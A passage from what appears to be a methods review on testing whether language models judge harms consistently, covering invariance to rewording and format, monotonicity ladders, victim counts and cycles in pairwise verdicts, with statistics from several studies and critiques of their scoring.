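| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

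Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the 7.5% flip rate for surface edits is largely within the noise floor, but their noise floor is too high for a fair comparison because it gives the model more opportunities to disagree with itself. It is the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all agree, while the flip rate compares one new run with the majority of those three. DeepSeek's flip rate after surface edits was even lower than its noise floor.

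If a model wavers between two verdicts, one extra run of the original would differ from the majority verdict one-third to two-thirds as often as three runs fail to agree. The fair noise floor for all four models is therefore roughly 3% to 5.5%, so surface edits probably do change a few verdicts. The 24.3% for point of view is far above the noise floor on either measure.

Flips were most common when the model had originally blamed both sides or neither, and least common when it had blamed the other party. Across all the altered posts, 58% of flips changed whether the model blamed the narrator at all, so most flips would have changed the advice a user got.

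The persuasive lines are a poor test of invariance because they add information. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him. He did the same thing in both versions, but a judge could reasonably take his lack of doubt as a sign that he didn't respect her choice.

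### Does it matter who tells the story?

The point-of-view result is weaker evidence than it appears that models respond to who is speaking, because 21.3% of verdicts flipped even when the narrator stayed the same. The original posts were in the first person, and one of the two versions kept them that way. It removed references to Reddit, replaced "Am I the asshole?" with a question about fault, and changed the instructions and answer labels. The other version also retold the events neutrally in the third person, and 27.3% of verdicts flipped.

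Changing the narrator and the tone therefore seems to have added only about six percentage points. Much of the rest may come from the new question, since someone can be at fault without being an asshole. The labels may also matter. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)".

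Even a rewrite that changes only the narrator might be relevant to blame. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what makes them look bad, so a careful judge may trust a first-person account less than a neutral one. First-person accounts can also contain evidence of remorse or contempt that a neutral retelling leaves out. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites can subtly change how the story presents someone's agency and intentions.

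The narrator's identity matters here only as evidence of what happened. If both versions say that a court has established the facts, and only the pronouns differ, the narrator's identity gives little reason to change the verdict. It also matters less for judging the severity of an injury than for assigning blame. A broken arm that heals in six weeks is equally bad whether the driver or a witness describes it.

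### Changing only the format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran their main format test on 1,200 original and altered posts, using four models and three alternative formats, for a total of 14,400 verdicts. The structured formats, in which the model had to choose one of the fixed verdicts, produced matching verdicts only 67.6% of the time. This is a clearer failure of invariance than the point-of-view result, because moving the same instructions to the system prompt adds no information about the dispute.

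They conclude that format matters more than any change to the story, but their samples don't support such a direct comparison. They chose the 1,200 posts so that GPT-4.1 had originally given each of four verdicts equally often. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, which was the most stable verdict. The format sample therefore contained a larger share of cases likely to flip. Each model's format figures in the table also rest on only 100 posts, so their margins of error are about six to ten percentage points.

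Changing the format made the models more lenient as well as less consistent. Across all format changes, 1,715 verdicts flipped from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 395 flipped the other way. When the researchers reran identical prompts on a separate sample, the corresponding counts were 20 and 15.

The largest effect came from giving the model the post with no instructions. 55% of verdicts differed from those in the standard format, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. But these answers were free text, so another model had to sort them into the five verdicts. On a validation sample, it agreed with two human annotators only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the answer blamed the narrator, so the shift towards leniency is more credible than the exact 55%.

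Extra reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats for 69.2% of posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so for 61.3% of posts, compared with 58.6% for its standard model.

### Unpleasant but irrelevant text

*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) places short, irrelevant stories before moral choices, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The stories are pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. An unpleasant one might describe a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties.

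The researchers measured the probability that a model would choose the action that followed a moral rule. In clear-cut cases, putting an unpleasant story before the question lowered this probability by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model. Neutral and pleasant stories also lowered it. The neutral stories help separate the effect of emotion from the effect of added text. Compared with them, unpleasant stories lowered the probability by at most a little over ten points in any model, so much of the larger drop in Llama apparently came from having extra text before the question, whatever its mood.

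Unpleasant stories also made small models judge other people more harshly. When Shaw and colleagues asked whether everyday actions were wrong, Qwen3 4B's probability of answering "It's wrong" was more than 15 percentage points higher after these stories than after neutral ones. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no statistically significant change on that question. Emotional distraction may be a much smaller problem in large models, but a single model is weak evidence for this.

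### Yes, no and doing nothing

Suppose someone asks a model whether they should report a colleague's lie, then asks in a new conversation whether they should keep quiet about it. If the model answers "no" both times, it has given incompatible advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested four models for this pattern in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the gap between the two wordings on dilemmas adapted from the same Reddit forum was 4.6 percentage points in people and 9.8 to 33.7 points in the models.

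The models also had a strong omission bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. In questions about helping others, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it required none. People chose it about half the time in both cases. Omission bias is a more debatable failure than the yes–no gap. Many people think causing a harm is worse than allowing one, which gives them a reason to treat acts and omissions differently, but nobody has a comparable reason to prefer the word "no".

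Cheung and colleagues traced both biases to the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the version before that training and a version trained on data from psychology experiments had neither. The comparison covers only one family of models, so chatbot training may not have the same effect in others.

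A gap between "yes" and "no" may arise because the model favours the word "no", favours whichever answer comes second, or is reluctant to affirm what the question proposes. Huang (2026) separated these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 20 moral dilemmas, ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, and about 1.35 million calls.

Huang asked whether each model approved of a course of action and also whether it opposed it. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model supports the action when "yes" means support, and $p_-$ the probability that it supports the action when "no" does. Then

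$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-,$$

where $z$ estimates the model's view of the action, and $b$ measures the pull of the answer format. If a model supports an action 20% of the time in the first wording and 90% in the second, $z$ is 0.10 and $b$ is −0.70. It slightly favours the action and strongly favours saying "no".

Putting "yes" first in half of the prompts separates a model's bias toward a word from its bias toward a position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1, of which −0.70 came from the word "no" and −0.21 from position.

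Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to test whether a model favoured affirming a proposal. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had looked nearly unbiased, with a total pull of −0.08. With neutral labels, it had a pull of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, whether that was approval or opposition. In a yes–no question, affirming always means saying "yes", so an aversion to that word could cancel out a tendency to affirm.

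All 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting had at least one measurable bias of this kind, though Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small ones. The problem that Cheung and colleagues found therefore persists in newer models, but these models don't simply prefer "no".

Huang also warns that a model's strong opinions can hide its sensitivity to wording. A phrase that adds 1 to the log-odds of a verdict raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 99% only to 99.6%. A model can therefore pass an invariance test because the harms were far apart, which is another reason to include close comparisons.

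To avoid the labels, researchers can let the model state its decision in its own words and have another model record which action it chose. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored. The recorded decisions also correlated well with ratings of the same actions (median 0.87). This method worked far better than Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's sorting of free text, probably because Huang's models had to choose between two stated actions, while Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's could give general advice.

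### Contradictions in the reasons

A flip rate doesn't capture conflicts between answers that reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for such conflicts by translating answers into modal logic, a formal language that can express what is necessary, possible, obligatory or forbidden. If an act is obligatory in one answer and forbidden in another, the formulas contradict each other.

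The researchers wrote four scenarios and, for each one, three prompts based on each of three schools of ethics. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, utilitarianism by consequences, and virtue ethics by character. Three small models answered the 36 prompts. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formulas, and the researchers compared each model's answers to the three prompts that shared a scenario and school.

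Their headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from seven of nine pairs of answers, all for one scenario under one school. Across all the scenarios and schools, their tables imply 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%. The models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

The prompts behind the 78% were also not paraphrases. The scenario concerns a woman with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband, and a child who comforts her with a lie. One prompt describes lying as a violation of a universal duty and ends with the question "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling the truth as putting a rigid rule above the duty to protect her, and ends with the same question. "This" refers to lying in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the second, so a consistent judge could well give different answers.

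The translation into logic may have created further contradictions. In one example, a model first answered that the right choice depended on motives and consequences, then that it depended on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as inconsistent because the formulas don't fully align, but a person could easily hold both views.

The paper also doesn't report how often repeated answers to an identical prompt contradict each other. A fairer test would use true paraphrases and measure that rate with the same translation applied. If it were also 18%, rewording would not be the cause of the contradictions.

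## Testing whether more harm is judged worse

An invariance test leaves the harm unchanged, while a monotonicity test increases it. Models do very well on one version of the monotonicity test and much worse on another, although part of the gap comes from how researchers score the tests.

### Comparing rungs with each other and with an outside harm

Suppose a careless driver breaks a pedestrian's arm, and a tester writes seven versions in which the arm takes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 or 14 weeks to heal. In a direct comparison, the tester shows the model two versions and asks which is worse. In an outside comparison, the tester pairs each version with the same alternative, such as the theft of a month's wages, and records how often the model judges the broken arm worse. That rate should never fall as the healing time grows.

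If a model judges the 8-week fracture worse than the theft and the theft worse than the 10-week fracture, its ordering is strange but not contradictory. As with the short and lasting fractures earlier, the judgments form a cycle if the model also judges the 10-week fracture worse than the 8-week one in a direct comparison. A tester who runs both kinds of comparison can therefore show that the model's judgments contradict each other, without relying on anyone else's view that a longer recovery is worse. A fall that stays on one side of 50% breaks monotonicity without creating a cycle.

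A test can use a fixed cut-off instead of an outside harm. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then changed each suspect's criminal record to make it clearly better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. They suggest that the rate was low because each case had only a few facts, which makes a simple rule easy to apply. GPT-3.5-turbo did much worse at forecasting quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. Its forecasts badly violated that constraint on 42% of those questions, and GPT-4's did on 16%.

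### Building and auditing 100 ladders

Ajayi and colleagues ran both kinds of comparison on a much larger scale. They began with the 510 outcomes behind the disputed 2025 claim that large models have coherent utilities. They removed all-or-nothing events, outcomes with no clear better or worse version, and outcomes that could vary only in number, such as sums of money. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for a single property to vary in each of the remaining 181, which produced 146 ladders. The original outcome became the fourth of seven rungs, and Opus wrote three less desirable and three more desirable versions. Human reviewers sent 35 ladders back for revision for problems such as changing several things at once.

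The ladders cover good outcomes as well as harms. One runs from a person feeling faintly content for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. Of the 100 ladders in the final set, 29 concern US politics, 15 personal finances and 11 human well-being. The model was asked which state of the world it would prefer, so the results are only indirect evidence of how it judges harm.

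To make sure that failures came from the tested models and not from bad ladders, the researchers had GPT-5.5 audit all 146.

| Check | Condition for keeping a ladder | Ladders kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | GPT-5.5 agrees with the intended order in at least 95% of 42 direct comparisons | 123 |
| Single property | no strong evidence that most steps change something else as well | 124 |
| Ranking | GPT-5.5 sorts the seven shuffled rungs into exactly the intended order | 109 |
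| All three | | 100 |

The single-property check was lenient. GPT-5.5 gave ten verdicts on each step between neighbouring rungs, and a step met the statistical threshold for "strongly suspect" only if all ten went against it. A ladder failed only if at least four of its six steps met that threshold. Only nine ladders passed outright. Another 115 were inconclusive, and the researchers kept them unless they failed another check.

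Some flaws can remain, such as the uneven wording of the happiness ladder. Its middle rung says only that a human is happy for ten minutes, while the rungs on either side describe the feeling at length, and the top rung adds involuntary laughter or tears. A model might respond to these differences in wording as well as to the amount of happiness. Ajayi and colleagues also acknowledge a related problem, that some neighbouring rungs may be too similar for a model to tell apart.

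### Scoring a seven-rung curve

Each model compared every rung with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, which took about 420,000 calls per model. For each ladder and fixed statement, the seven win rates form a curve, so 100 ladders produce 3,000 curves. Here is an invented curve for the fracture ladder, with the theft as the fixed statement.

| Weeks to heal | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
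| Times judged worse than the theft, out of 20 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Win rate | 10% | 20% | 35% | 60% | 45% | 75% | 90% |
| Closest curve that never falls | 10% | 20% | 35% | 52.5% | 52.5% | 75% | 90% |

*Strict monotonicity* requires $p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \dots \leq p_7$, where $p_t$ is the win rate at rung $t$. This curve fails because it falls from 60% to 45%. A model's score is the percentage of its curves that pass. The measure does not account for chance. If the true rate were 50% at both 8 and 10 weeks, a fall of this size or larger would occur about one time in five.

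*Isotonic R²* measures how close the curve comes to one that never falls. Isotonic regression finds the closest such curve, here by averaging the two rungs that are out of order. Writing $\hat{p}_t$ for the fitted values and $\bar{p}$ for the mean win rate,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \hat{p}_t)^2}{\sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2} \approx 0.98.$$

So a curve that fails the strict test can be almost perfectly monotonic by this measure. Ajayi and colleagues also fit a curve that never rises and report whichever fit is better. A model that judged fractures less bad the longer they took to heal could therefore score a perfect 1.

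The *Jonckheere–Terpstra test* checks for an overall upward trend by comparing every answer at a lower rung with every answer at a higher one. In the example, the model judged only the longer-lasting fracture worse than the theft in 3,637 of these pairs, and only the shorter-lasting one worse in 757. If there were no real trend, the chance of a result this lopsided would be well below one in a million.

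The *held-out prediction test* asks whether knowing the rung helps predict the model's choices. For each ladder, the researchers fitted

$$\Pr(\text{ladder outcome chosen}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta(t-4) + \gamma_c\big)$$

to 80% of the combinations of rung and fixed statement, then predicted the rest. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, $\alpha$ sets the baseline, $\beta$ is the effect of moving up one rung, and $\gamma_c$ allows for some fixed statements being harder to beat than others. Their accuracy score, the AUC, is the chance that a random trial on which the model chose the ladder outcome gets a higher prediction than a random trial on which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. They then shuffled the rung labels 200 times to see how well the equation predicted without that information. The held-out questions use the same ladders and mostly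 the same fixed statements, so a good score doesn't show that the trend extends to new outcomes.

### What the models scored

In direct comparisons, the models agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average. In outside comparisons, only 59.5% of a model's curves were strictly monotonic on average, and this share ranged from 10.1% to 80.1% across models. Yet isotonic R² averaged 0.932, and 77.2% of curves had a significant upward trend. In the held-out test, the rung helped predict choices for 95.1% of ladders, with an average AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.664 when the labels were shuffled. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that models respond to the rungs but don't reliably keep them in order.

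The gap between 97.3% and 59.5% is exaggerated because the first figure counts single answers and the second counts whole curves. A curve has six steps, so if each step independently had a 92% chance of not falling, about 60% of curves would pass. For the direct comparisons, an appendix reports a fairer counterpart, the share of ladders on which a model answered all 42 questions correctly, which is 54%. By this all-or-nothing standard, the models had trouble with both kinds of comparison.

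The reversals can still be striking. In an example from the authors' slides, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, chose between saving one alligator and giving a person ten minutes of happiness of varying intensity. It chose plain happiness less often than mild happiness, and the most intense happiness less often than the second most intense.

The 16 configurations cover ten models, six of them with reasoning both on and off. In the table, "trend" means the share of curves with a significant upward trend.

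| Model | Monotonic, reasoning off | Monotonic, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
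| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | not tested | 81.5% | not tested |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | not tested | 83.6% | not tested |
| Mistral Small | not tested | 59.8% | not tested | 84.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | not tested | 87.4% | not tested |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama 3.1 8B slightly outscored GPT-5.4 with reasoning on.

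Reasoning raised strict monotonicity by 32.9 percentage points in GPT-5.4 Nano, 20.2 in Mini and 17.3 in the full-sized model. The evidence that reasoning helps is weaker outside that family, with gains of 4.1 points for Opus and 2.1 for Nemotron and a loss of 8.8 for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The models may also have done very different amounts of reasoning, because the researchers capped output at 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT models and 3,000 for the others.

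Reasoning also made significant upward trends less common in all six models. Some of the gain in monotonicity may therefore come from curves becoming flatter and so having fewer declines. The held-out test doesn't show whether this happened, because reasoning raised Nano's AUC both with the original labels, from 0.854 to 0.943, and with shuffled labels, from 0.615 to 0.679.

Scores varied widely by topic. Strict monotonicity averaged 38% on personal freedom, 40% on religion and 68% on life and species with reasoning off, and 39%, 43% and 89% with reasoning on. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreement in their training data about religion and freedom. But the final set contains only one ladder on religion, three on personal freedom and four on life and species, so a few badly written rungs could produce differences like these. GPT-5.4's improvement on religion from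 7% to 10% is one more curve out of 30.

### A flat curve passes

Strict monotonicity forbids a fall but doesn't require a rise, so a model can get a perfect score by rating every step of the ladder the same. For example, three models might not rank the fractures against the theft.

| How the model answers | Win rates | Curves that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option shown | exactly 50% at every rung | 100% |
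| Makes an arbitrary choice at each rung and repeats it all 20 times | 0% or 100% | 6% |
| Picks at random on every trial | around 50%, with sampling error | 0.2% |

Seven rungs with two possible results each make 128 patterns, and only eight of them never fall from one rung to the next, which gives the 6%. The 0.2% assumes 20 independent trials at each rung. None of these models is sensitive to healing time, yet their scores cover the whole range.

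Ajayi and colleagues ran every trial at temperature 0, so the ten repeats in each order were probably close to copies of one another. Even a very slight preference looks decisive at temperature 0, yet they read win rates near 0% and 100% as decisive commitments. Near-copies also undermine the trend test, which treats every trial as separate evidence. If a model changed its answer only at the top rung and repeated the new answer 20 times, the test would show an overwhelming trend.

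Opus 4.6 has the highest score for strict monotonicity, but its average curves are unusually flat. With reasoning on, 80.1% of its curves passed and only 58.0% had a significant upward trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A coherent model could produce a flat curve, for example by rejecting ten minutes of happiness at every rung when the alternative is preventing a death. But we can't tell from such a one-sided comparison whether the model keeps the rungs in order. The fixed statements were the same for all 100 ladders, so many of them were probably far better or far worse than every rung. Opus's top score is therefore weak evidence that it is the most coherent model in the study.

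The lowest score, from GLM-4.5 Base, has the opposite problem. This model has had no chatbot training, and the researchers scored it by token probabilities instead of sampled answers. Probabilities almost never tie, so a fall from 0.412 to 0.411 is enough for a curve to fail. In a model answering at temperature 0, the same fall would leave the answer unchanged. The base model's isotonic R² (0.964) and share of significant trends (87.4%) were both the second highest in the study, which suggests that its curves mostly rose with small dips. In an appendix, the researchers attribute its low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but that conflicts with the trend test, which counted only upward trends. The difference in scoring also weakens their other explanation, that a base model contains many personas. Without the base model, the average rises to 62.8%.

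A better score would ignore flat curves, or at least report them separately, and would count a fall only if it exceeded the noise floor. The paper's appendix defines measures that allow for sampling error, but the headline figures don't use them. The score should also include a separate count of falls that cross 50%, because those are the ones that create cycles. Fluri and colleagues did something similar when they counted only bail decisions that changed.

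### More victims

The ladders don't include outcomes that differ only in the number of people harmed, so they can't show whether a model judges harm to five people worse than the same harm to one. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, came closer to testing this with 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each dilemma, the model chose which of two groups of one to five people to save. When the groups differed in size, the researchers scored the choices from 0, for always saving the smaller group, to 1, for always saving the larger.

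Models gave more weight to numbers when they reasoned. They averaged 0.641 when they chose first and explained afterwards, and 0.792 when they reasoned first. Six models trained to reason at length scored between 0.87 and 1.00. Similar models without that training scored between 0.58 and 0.95, even though the prompt told them to think before choosing.

A score below 1 doesn't prove incoherence, however, because the groups also differed in age, gender, fitness or social status. A model that saves one doctor over five criminals may be applying a consistent, if objectionable, ranking. A test of monotonicity would keep the doctor fixed and add criminals one at a time. A model that saves two criminals over the doctor should also save five. Samway and colleagues average the two-person and five-person cases, so their scores don't show whether models meet this condition.

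*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the numbers more systematically, from sacrificing ten lives to save one to sacrificing one to save ten. When the dilemma was presented in text, most models became more likely to act as the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed rose. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6. When the dilemma was shown as an image, the ratio often had less effect. A model that responds to the number of victims in text may therefore fail to do so when the same facts are in an image.

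Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) also found a response in the expected direction in *ManagerBench*, where models acted as managers and chose between a profitable action that harmed some people and a safer, less effective one. Every model avoided harm more often when the action affected 15% of people than when it affected 5%. These results are averages over many scenarios and could hide reversals in individual ones. Some models also did little to weigh the harm they avoided. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the safe option in 96% of the cases involving people, but when the profitable action damaged only cheap, replaceable objects, it still chose that action just 13% of the time.

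*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports the clearest result in the wrong direction. Sixteen models decided how much of a hypothetical $5 to donate in a humanitarian crisis affecting between one person and three million. The average donation fell from $3.29 for a single victim to $2.38 for three million. Llama 3 70B's donations fell steeply, while those of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B didn't change with the number of victims.

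Raiyan argues that a rational agent's donations should rise with the number of victims. But donations also depend on what the money can do, not only on how bad the crisis is. Five dollars might feed one child for several days but make no visible difference to three million people. A donor could coherently consider the larger crisis far worse and still give it less. The fall in donations would be a failure of monotonicity only if the models had been rating how bad each crisis was.

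In another experiment, the number of victims made no difference once the models had a full description of them. One victim received $3.60 on average and a group of eight received $3.59. This flat response would pass a monotonicity test, but few people would call it a sensible way to weigh eight victims against one. A tester who cares about scope has to require the amount to rise with the number of victims, at least when the numbers differ greatly.

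### One at a time or side by side

A model may seem insensitive to quantity only because it has nothing to compare the quantity with. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. They fitted the ratings with a curve proportional to $x^{\rho}$, where $x$ is the amount. Doubling the amount doubles the rating when $\rho = 1$, but when $\rho = 0.2$, a sixtyfold increase only slightly more than doubles it.

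The nine chatbot models in the main experiment rated each outcome in a separate prompt, and their exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. When two of them, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, rated all the outcomes in a single prompt, their exponents rose from about 0.2 to between 0.87 and 0.98. Showing a model its own earlier ratings had an intermediate effect. The ratings concern money and feelings, so harm ratings may behave differently, but a tester can easily try both separate prompts and a single prompt.

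Whether separate ratings or ratings from a list matter more depends on how the system is used. A filter usually sees one text at a time, so separate ratings better match its use. A list may also create the order the tester hopes to find, because a model that sees every amount can space its ratings evenly. People's moral ratings also depend on the method. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* (2026) reports that changing how people rated severity reversed the conclusion of a study of moral luck, the tendency to judge people by results they couldn't control.

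Presenting options side by side doesn't always make the number of victims count for more. When the models in Raiyan's study considered a named girl and a large group of anonymous victims separately, they gave $2.94 to the girl and $2.78 to the group. When they had to divide $5 between the two, they gave the girl $2.47 and the group $1.28. Raiyan concludes that joint evaluation weakens the preference for a named victim, but in these results the gap widened from 16 cents to $1.19.

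### Scales for harmful text

Judgments that classify can fail in the same way. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) tested language models that score how harmful a chatbot's reply is. One of these judges gave harmful replies a lower average score than replies that were irrelevant or merely repeated the request. Disclaimers in the harmful replies seem to have lowered their scores, because a judge told to ignore disclaimers got the order right. Instructions did not prevent another error. A judge gave an average harm score of 0.96 out of 1 to replies that agreed to help but offered nothing useful, even though it was told to treat them as harmless.

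A rating scale can also fail without an obvious reversal. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated how severe a text has to be before raters move from each answer on a scale to the next. These thresholds should rise in order. When language models did the rating, the thresholds for respect and humiliation were in order, but those for violence, dehumanisation and genocide were not. Thresholds out of order usually mean that some middle answer is not the most likely one at any level of severity, so the scale makes fewer distinctions than it appears to. They don't mean that the models rated worse texts lower. The models still agreed closely about violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, so checking agreement between models would not have revealed the problem.

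## Testing for cycles in pairwise verdicts

A test for cycles works even on comparisons where careful people disagree, like the lie and the theft, whereas a monotonicity test needs pairs of harms whose order nobody disputes. The tester collects a verdict on every pair in a set of harms and checks whether any ranking fits all the verdicts. The check is easy, but it is harder to choose harms that could reveal a cycle and to decide what counts as one when a model's verdicts vary.

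### Counting cycles

Twenty harms make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If the model gives a verdict on every pair, with no ties, the tester only has to check the groups of three for cycles, because any longer cycle includes three harms that form a cycle themselves. Suppose the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, C worse than D, and D worse than A. If it also judges C worse than A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it judges A worse than C, then A, C and D form one.

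The tester doesn't have to inspect all 1,140 groups of three either. In any three harms that don't form a cycle, the model judges exactly one worse than both of the others. If the model judges harm $i$ worse than $w_i$ others, that harm is the worst in $w_i(w_i-1)/2$ groups of three. The remaining groups are the cycles:

$$\text{cycles} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} - \sum_i \frac{w_i(w_i-1)}{2}.$$

Pairwise verdicts on three harms can form eight patterns, two of which are cycles. If a model's verdicts are coin flips, about a quarter of all groups of three will be cycles. With 20 harms, that is about 285 of the 1,140 groups, which is close to the maximum possible of 330.

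The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far a model's verdicts are from a ranking. As Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober show in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), a single odd verdict among 102 items can create one cycle or a hundred. Suppose a model's verdicts on 20 harms fit a ranking, except that it judges the mildest harm worse than the most severe. That verdict creates 18 cycles. If the reversed verdict is instead between two harms two places apart, it creates one. A tester should therefore also report the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking.

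### Why the harms should be close

In a hypothetical test, 20 harms fall into five tiers of four, with large differences in severity between tiers. The model always ranks harms from different tiers correctly but chooses at random between harms from the same tier. Three harms can form a cycle only if they all come from the same tier, which is true of 20 of the 1,140 possible triples. About five of those 20 will form cycles, so the cycle rate is 0.4%.

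This model gives no consistent verdict on any of the 30 close comparisons, yet its overall cycle rate looks excellent. If the tester counts only the 20 groups of close harms, the cycle rate is 25%, the same as coin flips would produce. The rate of under 1% that Mazeika and colleagues reported for large models in 2025 is hard to interpret for the same reason. So the tester should find close harms in a small first round, then collect fresh verdicts on every pair among them and report the cycle rate for those groups separately.

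If a model treats three harms as equally bad but has to choose between each pair, its majority verdicts will form a cycle about a quarter of the time, however often the tester repeats the questions. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that choice probabilities near 50% can make statistical tests report false violations at a very high rate, especially in small samples. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) adds that the theory behind existing tests assumes no pair has a choice probability of exactly one half. A set of deliberately close harms may well violate that assumption.

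A cycle is much stronger evidence of incoherence when the model decides all three pairs firmly. If it makes each of the choices that form the cycle only 52% of the time, it may have no preference, but indifference can't explain making each of them 90% of the time.

### Transitivity when verdicts vary

Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that a model judges harm $x$ worse than harm $y$. Researchers define transitivity for such probabilities in several ways, and a model can satisfy one definition but not another.

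*Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if $P_{xy} \geq 1/2$ and $P_{yz} \geq 1/2$, then $P_{xz} \geq 1/2$. This means the majority verdicts must form a ranking. Wasson and colleagues' version, the weak utility model, requires that there be some ranking the AI system follows at least half of the time on every pair.

The 90% version, called the high certainty model, requires an AI system to follow a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

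*Strong stochastic transitivity* requires $P_{xz}$ to be at least as high as the larger of $P_{xy}$ and $P_{yz}$ when both are at least one half. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also defines a moderate form, which uses roughly the smaller of the two. The strong form follows from the idea of a severity scale. If the theft is somewhat worse than the lie, and the lie is somewhat worse than the short fracture, then the theft and the fracture are furthest apart on the scale, and the verdict between them should be the clearest.

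*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical methods, notes that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies the strong form. This model gives each item one score and predicts each choice from the difference between two scores. If the theft has a 70% chance of being chosen over the lie, and the lie has an 80% chance of being chosen over the fracture, the odds multiply, so the theft has about a 90% chance of being chosen over the fracture.

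*A mixture of rankings* allows the model to draw a different ranking each time, as long as every one is transitive. Take the verdicts "theft worse than lie", "lie worse than fracture" and "fracture worse than theft", which together form a cycle. Any ranking agrees with at most two of them. However the model mixes its rankings, the three probabilities can therefore add up to at most 2. This is equivalent to the triangle inequality,

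$$P_{xy} + P_{yz} - P_{xz} \leq 1.$$

The mixture standard also has a geometric form. With three harms, the three choice probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Six corners are rankings and two are cycles. A mixture is a weighted average of rankings, so it lies inside the shape that the six ranking corners enclose, called the linear ordering polytope. The triangle inequalities describe this polytope completely for up to five harms, but larger sets need further conditions.

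The table applies the standards to five sets of probabilities. The top two rows are examples from Wasson and colleagues, and the 90–90–70 row comes from Regenwetter and colleagues.

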